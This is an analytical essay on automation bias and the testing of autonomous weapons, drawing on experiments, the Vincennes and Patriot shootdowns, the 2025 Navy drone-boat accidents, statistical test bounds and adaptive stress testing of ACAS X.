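In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured both kinds of automation bias for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had a computer aid meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

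Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve that it did not. The abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the figures given to NASA they did so only on the events where the aid went wrong. For a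 weapon, the average can be dangerously misleading, because eleven extra correct identifications do not make up for six strikes on the wrong people.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it less reliable than it was. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Operators' stated doubts about a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it.

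Skitka then tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, nor did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not help either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. The second student in each pair might have caught more errors without the multiplication problems they also had to work through.

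Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline pilots chances to commit both kinds in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect overall. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared.

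### From the public to the military

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn studied the question using a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

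Researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and found a similar pattern. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for those with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. But switching can also correct a wrong answer, so these rates show more about who defers to AI than about who defers to it wrongly. Background is also a poor predictor of any one person's behaviour, since the statistical models account for at most a few per cent of the variation.

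Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who do the task in practice, because there was no reason to think the two groups would do it differently. Three years later, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cast doubt on this. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusted for other differences.

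The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. Even so, the two groups answered three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers with far more exposure to AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that military training caused the difference.

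Their finding on distrust is harder to accept. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion. But they counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it, and their 516 cadet trials are close to the total expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 AI conditions out of 9 ≈ 524). If so, a cadet who was right from the start and then saw the AI agree would count as having rejected its advice. They concede that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

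The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. This was sensible given what they had been told, but the adviser described this way was no more accurate than the other. A crew told that its weapon has passed its tests will probably rely on it more, so an inadequate test can make operators less watchful as well as let a fault through.

Kahn and colleagues tested students with an average age of 22, who identified still pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the results tell us little about a sergeant six hours into a watch. Reviews of the wider field find the same weakness. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems,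 most of them done in laboratories and with limited application to the real world. Experiments on lay people are good evidence that automation bias exists and that certain remedies fail to remove it. They don't show the error rate for a trained crew, which might be lower because the crew knows the job or higher because it has watched the weapon work properly for years.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and directs missiles, recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain ordered the missiles fired, so this was not an autonomous engagement,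 but it casts serious doubt on the expectation that a human supervisor will catch a machine's mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. But the crew could only have rejected the output if they had taken it in. The Navy's own inquiry put more weight on stress and on the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. On that account, the operators believed they were reporting the altitude reading and never consciously overruled it. The airline pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues similarly remembered cues that were never there.

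The display made it easier to confuse a climb with a descent, because it gave altitude as a number and an operator had to compare successive numbers to tell which was happening. The fighter code probably came from a military aircraft at the airfield the airliner had taken off from, because an operator had left his interrogation equipment pointed there after the airliner moved away. If so, the reading was accurate but belonged to another aircraft, and the operator misunderstood what he was reading.

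Loss of situation awareness describes this case better than automation bias, because the altitude data were correct and the crew acted against them. The best argument for automation bias is that the crew accepted one machine reading, the fighter code, despite other readings that contradicted it, but that reading was not a machine error either. The label matters because the two call for opposite remedies. A crew trained to be more suspicious of Aegis would have been no safer that morning, and greater trust in its altitude data might have saved the airliner. A test of Aegis's tracking accuracy would also have found nothing wrong.

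### Why reliability can make supervision worse

Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Failures in these systems are too rare for operators to practise dealing with them as part of the job.

Suppose a gun makes a wrong decision in one of every 20 engagements, and an improved version does so in one of every 2,000. An operator who sees 400 engagements during a posting, mostly in exercises, would see about 20 failures with the old gun. With the new one, he would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9995 to the power of 400). Most operators of the new gun would finish the posting without having had to intervene, and would have learned from experience that they never need to.

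Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People seem to watch an aid more closely after they have seen it fail.

The improved gun may still be safer overall. If operators catch 90 per cent of the old gun's errors and only 20 per cent of the new gun's, an error goes uncaught once in 200 engagements with the old gun and once in 2,500 with the new one. The danger is that a planner will assume operators still catch 90 per cent of errors with the new gun. He would then expect one uncaught error in 20,000 engagements, when the actual rate is eight times as high.

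### Can training and design correct this?

Many researchers think these errors are largely correctable. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined driver-assistance, airliner and air-defence incidents and concluded that organisations can reduce the bias through training, design and procedures. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could work, though he added that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military at present.

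Teaching students about automation bias cut their commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment, and the cadet study, which measured only commission errors, is consistent with this result. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This is a serious gap for autonomous weapons, because an operator who approves each strike mainly risks commission errors, whereas one who supervises an autonomous weapon often has to step in when it has reported nothing wrong.

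Simulators can restore some of the lost practice by presenting rare failures often. Bainbridge recommended them, and warned against raising the failure rate of the real system instead, since operators would then stop trusting it. She also noted that trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. They can teach general strategies for unfamiliar situations, but a crew cannot rehearse a particular emergent behaviour before someone has discovered it.

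Better design may do more than instruction to prevent mode confusion and misread displays. A spoken warning that a gun can now fire without permission is harder to misunderstand than a small coloured icon, and an arrow for "climbing" would have saved the Vincennes crew from having to calculate whether the aircraft was gaining altitude. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. For automation bias, the research that Kahn and colleagues summarise supports interfaces that make users check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and Skitka's work with a "Verify" prompt suggests that merely asking users to check achieves little.

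Weapons that use machine learning make both remedies harder to apply. Puscas notes that dashboards showing part of an AI's reasoning can help operators understand it, but also give them more to interpret, which can weaken their control. If the system keeps learning in service, crews need further training to keep their mental models and trust in line with it. Without that training, an operator who understood the weapon well when it passed its tests may misunderstand it a year later because its behaviour has changed.

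## Two cases in which both risks appeared: Patriot in 2003 and the Navy's drone boats in 2025

The US Army crews who operated the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had trained on it for their jobs, whereas students and cadets in experiments usually have only a few minutes with the machine they are judging. The Patriot crews still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar.

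A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. According to MIT Technology Review, its computer sorts the objects it tracks into categories such as aircraft and ballistic missiles, and shows the results as icons on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definition. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of its operators' vigilance.

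The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's part in the war. The Army had sent Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. The system had no assigned role against aircraft, though its batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and probably destroyed every one, so the board judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence.

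### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The battery sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

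The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, including the rule Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The rule was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The inquiry thought the rule should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

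The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit alerted the crew. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as another factor, though a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, which planners had set without allowing for where the Patriots were.

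The transponder was the only component that clearly broke. The classification rule worked as written, the aircraft flew the approved descent and the crew obeyed the rules of engagement. Much of the failure therefore came from how these elements interacted. The operators had also learned to trust the system, so they believed the symbol it displayed.

It is unclear which firing mode the battery was in. The inquiry names "autonomous" operation as a factor, but the word here means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The inquiry also says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley, however, blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

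Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may start from different moments, such as the first appearance of the symbol and the last chance to fire, but neither source explains the gap. The British figure is probably the better guide to the whole episode, since the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

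A short delay in firing might have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and engage early. US Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

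### The F-16 and the radar

In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16, which responded by attacking the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt.

Much less is public about this incident. The board's unclassified summary does not give the battery's mode, its classification of the F-16, what its crew saw or how long anyone had to react. The dangerous misunderstanding was the pilot's, who had to work out what kind of system was tracking the aircraft and whether it was about to fire. A test of Patriot alone could have revealed the mistaken tracking but not the pilot's response to it.

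### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only that the crews prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switched on its seeker near the end of its flight to find the ballistic missile. The seeker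 detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either mistake is mode confusion, and the precaution taken after the Tornado incident had made it more likely. With the batteries in automatic mode, switching from standby to ready was enough to fire, although "ready" still sounded like a preparatory step.

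These accounts do not include the director's decision time, though Hawley notes that ballistic-missile engagements are often too short for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission. An operator could still abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not done so. Hawley considers the board's recommendation hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

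Hawley's two accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he described a false track and said the interceptor had found the aircraft by chance. The difference matters for testing because a trial in which Patriot had to tell aircraft from missiles might have exposed the first fault, but exposing the second would have required a trial with radar interference, a friendly aircraft in the wrong place and a crew using the standby arrangement.

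The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This effectively took Patriot out of the war, but no more ballistic missiles came.

### What earlier tests had shown and what was new

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is more likely. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army told units in its first guidance not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to direct each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

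The Army had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, Hawley reports. The encrypted IFF mode had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

Combat added far more traffic. Over 30 days, about 60 Patriot batteries operated among some 41,000 coalition flights and engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft.

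The false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown may also have been new. Many Patriot radars were operating in the region, and some may have interfered with one another, though the public evidence does not establish this. If interference caused the track, tests with a single battery could not have reproduced it. The standby arrangement was certainly new to the campaign, and units must have had little time to test it.

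### Why the Army did not act on the findings

Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made warnings easy to dismiss. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air-defence command and argued with the people developing Patriot and its training, but he says he "got nowhere". The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged part of the result, namely that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

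The way the Army ran its tests also made the findings easier to ignore. It treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance. Human-factors specialists concentrated on displays and controls and relied heavily on questionnaires, even though an operator who doesn't understand a new function can't report what is wrong with it. When human problems did appear, officials commonly attributed them to isolated training gaps that instructors could fix later, but most of those problems went unfixed.

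The developers also knew that Patriot's classifications were unreliable and expected operators to compensate, but no test established whether they could. The crews' training and tactics did not cover the problem either, so the people who were supposed to catch the errors had little reason to expect any. *Machine Failing* (2024) also looks beyond the crews, using the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory about flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software.

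Hawley has a stake in this account, because he lost the argument he describes and later events seemed to prove him right. But he says his own profession also missed the problem, and the Defense Science Board independently criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust the software. Both Hawley and the Board wanted operators to have more control.

The Army then built a software update, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults of 2003. In its operational test a few years later, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The Army's evaluators concluded that the update required more of operators than the current training standard provided. Even so, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred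 in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The Navy's drone boats

There is much less evidence about the US Navy's two accidents in 2025. The Navy was testing small uncrewed boats off California, including the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies. The boats can carry weapons, but neither accident involved a decision to fire. The accidents are therefore only indirect evidence about unintended engagement, though they are direct evidence about how autonomous boats interact with other software, other vessels and people.

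On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who, citing a preliminary investigation, said an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command.

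Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post quoting a later account of what appears to be the same test, adds that the towed boats had their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. Crews were not supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were well out to sea. If this is right, the captain had good reason to treat the boat behind as inert, and would have been wrong about its state without misreading any display.

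In the second accident, in July, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and disclosed it on 20 August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a motionless grey one at high speed.

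Reuters' account of the cause comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter. The source said both accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That would fit a fleet in which one company builds the hull and another supplies its steering software. Each product could pass its own tests even if the two were inconsistent about whether an engine should be running.

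Reuters also reported, citing two people, that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The timing suggests that the pause may be connected to the accidents, but nobody has said publicly that L3Harris software caused either one, and the company said it stood behind its product.

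There may have been an earlier warning in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that repeats Wall Street Journal reporting, describes an attempt to launch 30 drone boats that month. The boats, which relied on Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled, becoming a possible hazard to other vessels. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. There is no evidence that the same fault stalled the boat in July. Idling after a bad command is sensible for a lone boat but dangerous in a fast-moving group.

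### Which risk came first, and would a better test have caught it?

In both Patriot shootdowns, the computer unexpectedly reported a missile that wasn't there, and people then acted on the report. The crews' misunderstanding began earlier, because years of training had taught them that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. In the F/A-18 case, the false track alone would have harmed nobody while the launchers stayed on standby. It led to a launch only because the director was mistaken about the mode.

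A better test would probably have caught the Tornado failure. Testers could have flown or simulated flights with silent transponders along the planned return routes and seen whether the missile symbol appeared. Since the descent met a fixed rule, the symbol should have appeared repeatedly. At the wartime rate, two hundred ordinary friendly flights would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of including a shootdown. But the Army already had test results showing misclassification, so a further test would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

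The F/A-18 failure was harder to find before the war because part of it depended on the standby procedure, which did not yet exist. Once units had adopted standby, a short rehearsal could have exposed the danger. Trainers would only have needed to inject a false ballistic-missile track, leave the batteries in automatic mode and watch what the tactical director ordered. They would not have needed to know where a false track might come from in combat.

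The order in which the two risks appeared is uncertain in the boat accidents. In the capsizing, an operator may have sent the command by mistake, or software may have sent it while everyone believed the engine was safely off. In the collision, the stall came first, but "human error" could mean anything from a wrong setting to a supervisor who failed to notice that the second boat was still moving. Operator misunderstanding is therefore plausible at best.

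Anonymous sourcing weakens the evidence for what caused the accidents more than the evidence that they happened. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the capsizing, and Reuters verified the collision videos with two sources and by matching the landscape and the boat's markings. If Reuters' source was mistaken about the communication breakdown, the main reason for calling these failures emergent disappears, and a faulty component in each boat might explain the accidents.

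The boat tests exposed faults before the boats went to war, although at some risk to a captain. Cheaper trials might have found the faults earlier. Engineers could have sent stray engine commands to a boat tied up at a dock, and simulated one boat heading towards another that had stopped without warning.

The boats have since moved quickly towards operational use. In July 2026 US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike an Iranian naval base, and the Navy used a GARC in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The Navy may have corrected the faults by then. However, no official finding on the collision appears to be public, so other programmes have no known cause to test for.

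## How many tests are enough, and how simulations are searched for rare behaviour

When testers do not know what fault to look for, they can run many realistic trials and count the failures. If a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of engagements and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures occur, statisticians usually set an upper bound on the failure rate at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. This 95 per cent upper bound is about 3/*n*.

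| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 60 | 4.9 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 |

Sixty live trials would be a large programme for an expensive missile, yet a weapon that fails almost once in every 20 engagements could still pass all of them. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials if none fail and about 47,000 if one does. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem, and O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimate that they would need to drive billions of miles on real roads to validate their safety claims statistically.

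Simulation makes it practical to run this many tests. If each simulated mission takes three hours, 30,000 of them take about ten years on one computer but less than four days on a thousand. The bound then applies to the simulated weapon in its simulated surroundings, and to the real weapon only as far as the simulation is accurate.

### Why the bound is too optimistic in war

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If a team runs six trials a day for ten days and the fault depends on the day's weather, the team effectively has closer to ten trials than 60, and the bound rises from 5 per cent to as much as 26 per cent. Failures in war are also likely to cluster, because every copy of a weapon runs the same software. An average of one failure in 10,000 engagements could mean 20 failures in one night and none in the rest of 200,000 engagements.

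It also assumes that the software stays fixed, so strictly, every update restarts the count. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes in configuration make it harder to generalise from particular tests. A system that learns in service can change without any update. The department's later guidebook, on autonomous systems, gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Earlier tests on brown ground would then no longer show how it behaves. The guidebook says that systems that learn in service are not yet widespread.

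The assumption that test conditions represent real ones is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose a weapon fails in 20 per cent of foggy engagements and never in clear air. If three of its 60 trials take place in fog, it has about an even chance of passing all 60 (0.8³ = 0.51). In a campaign with fog half the time, it would fail in 10 per cent of engagements, twice the upper bound the testers reported. Their calculation would be correct, but only for the mix of weather in the trials.

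The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. If testers judge the earlier evidence to be worth 240 clean trials, 60 new ones lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 per cent. But four-fifths of the evidence then depends on their judgement that the earlier results still apply, which a software update or a new theatre of war puts in doubt.

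### A million combinations

Repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much the weapon's performance varies under those conditions, but little about how it performs under others. Testers therefore also need coverage, the range of conditions in which they understand how the system behaves. This is different from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, because a weapon can run every line of its code in clear weather without being tested in any other.

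The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten factors under weather alone, from temperature and humidity to sun angle and visibility. With only four levels per factor, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all would take nearly 480 years at six live trials a day. After adding terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy action, the guidebook estimates that the possible conditions could easily number in the billions to trillions.

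Combinatorial designs reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten factors with four settings each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 720. A single test covers 45 of these. A test at night in fog and high wind, for example, covers night with fog, night with wind, and fog with wind. Any design needs at least 16 tests, because each test covers only one of the 16 combinations for a given pair of factors, but existing algorithms can cover all 720 in a few dozen tests. The method works well if most faults depend on only one or two settings.

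A suite of 30 tests will usually miss a fault that occurs only when five factors each have a particular setting. With four settings per factor, any five of the ten factors have 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of settings, and 30 tests can include at most 30 of these, or about 3 per cent. Testing every combination for every set of five factors would take at least 1,024 tests, and usually several times as many, which is feasible in simulation but rarely in live trials.

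The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003 required about five conditions to coincide: batteries in automatic mode, launchers on standby, a false missile track, an order to bring the launchers to ready, and a friendly aircraft in the interceptor's path. Six tests are enough to try every combination of any two among ten such yes-or-no conditions, but they can include at most six of the 32 combinations of any five. A computer could easily have run all 32, but testers would first have had to list standby launchers as a condition.

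Tests that keep their settings fixed throughout also miss faults that depend on timing. The patrol boat described earlier misjudged a friendly vessel only because the swell hid it every four seconds, and a test labelled "moderate swell" might use a different interval. If a simulated run has 50 steps and one of four things can happen at each, there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences.

### Random variation and malformed inputs

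Automatic domain randomisation, which engineers also use to train models, draws the conditions of each simulated run at random. It can vary the light, terrain and objects in the scene, as well as the weapon's sensor noise and mechanical limits. It produces odd combinations that a person might not think of, but it can't concentrate on the dangerous ones. If a fault occurs in one run in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Experts also have to choose sensible ranges for these conditions, or the runs will include unrealistic weather and miss some of the weather that does occur.

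Fuzz testing feeds a program invalid or unexpected inputs to see whether it handles them safely. It is cheap and does not need a realistic battlefield. A fuzz test of the Navy's drone boats might have sent engine commands in the wrong order or while the autonomy software was off. The method is better at finding crashes and poor error handling than at finding bad decisions based on valid data. For example, twenty patrol drones could follow one another towards a fishing boat without any of them receiving an invalid input.

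Adversarial testers attack the system and use the result of each attempt to plan the next. People might paint misleading patterns on a decoy, or an algorithm might adjust the decoy's appearance thousands of times. Automated searches use the same feedback, and can also look for failures caused by chance rather than by an enemy.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any system will fail if its surroundings are harsh enough. A car cannot avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment, so its designers learn little from finding that crash in simulation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

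A disturbance is anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's turn. If *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t* and *sₜ* is the state of the simulation at that moment, the search looks for the sequence that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the last state is a failure. Each term is the likelihood of one disturbance in the situation at the time, according to a model that experts write or engineers fit to data. The procedure runs as follows:

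1. The search algorithm resets the simulator to a starting situation.
2. It picks a disturbance, and the simulator moves forward one step while the system under test responds.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether the system has failed.
4. The algorithm keeps adding disturbances until the system fails or time runs out, and then scores the whole run.
5. It starts again, favouring disturbances that led to high scores but still trying some that it has rarely used.

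The scoring turns the search into a reinforcement learning problem. Each step scores the logarithm of its disturbance's likelihood, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Only runs that end safely lose further points, according to their miss distance, a measure of how near they came to failing. For example, three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, score a total of 3 × ln 0.1, or −6.9, while a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2. If both runs end in failure, the search keeps the first.

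The miss distance guides the algorithm before it has found any failure, because a run that misses by 50 metres scores better than one that misses by 500. Testers have to scale the penalty for missing carefully. If a quiet run that misses by five metres loses only five points, it scores higher than both failures in the example, and the search will settle on a safe run.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had access only to compiled software and could not see its internal state, so their algorithm controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, which also let engineers replay any failure exactly. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

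The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each, and found near collisions in 25. Given the same computing time as their method, plain random sampling found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters.

One of the three-aircraft failures is a clear case of emergent behaviour. Aircraft with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level and the others go round it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, all three follow the same instruction, and they converge without gaining any vertical separation. No test with two aircraft could have revealed this. The developers already knew about the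 problem, but the search found it without being directed to it.

The near collisions rarely had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft were turning towards each other, one had already made two vertical manoeuvres, and they crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction. A test design that covered only pairs of settings would probably have missed it.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side, rewarding the search when one failed and the other stayed safe. They searched 27,000 paths for failures of each system and found 28 that led to a near collision only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. A weapon's testers could compare an old software release with its replacement in this way to look directly for faults that the update introduced. They would still need to search separately for faults that both releases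 share.

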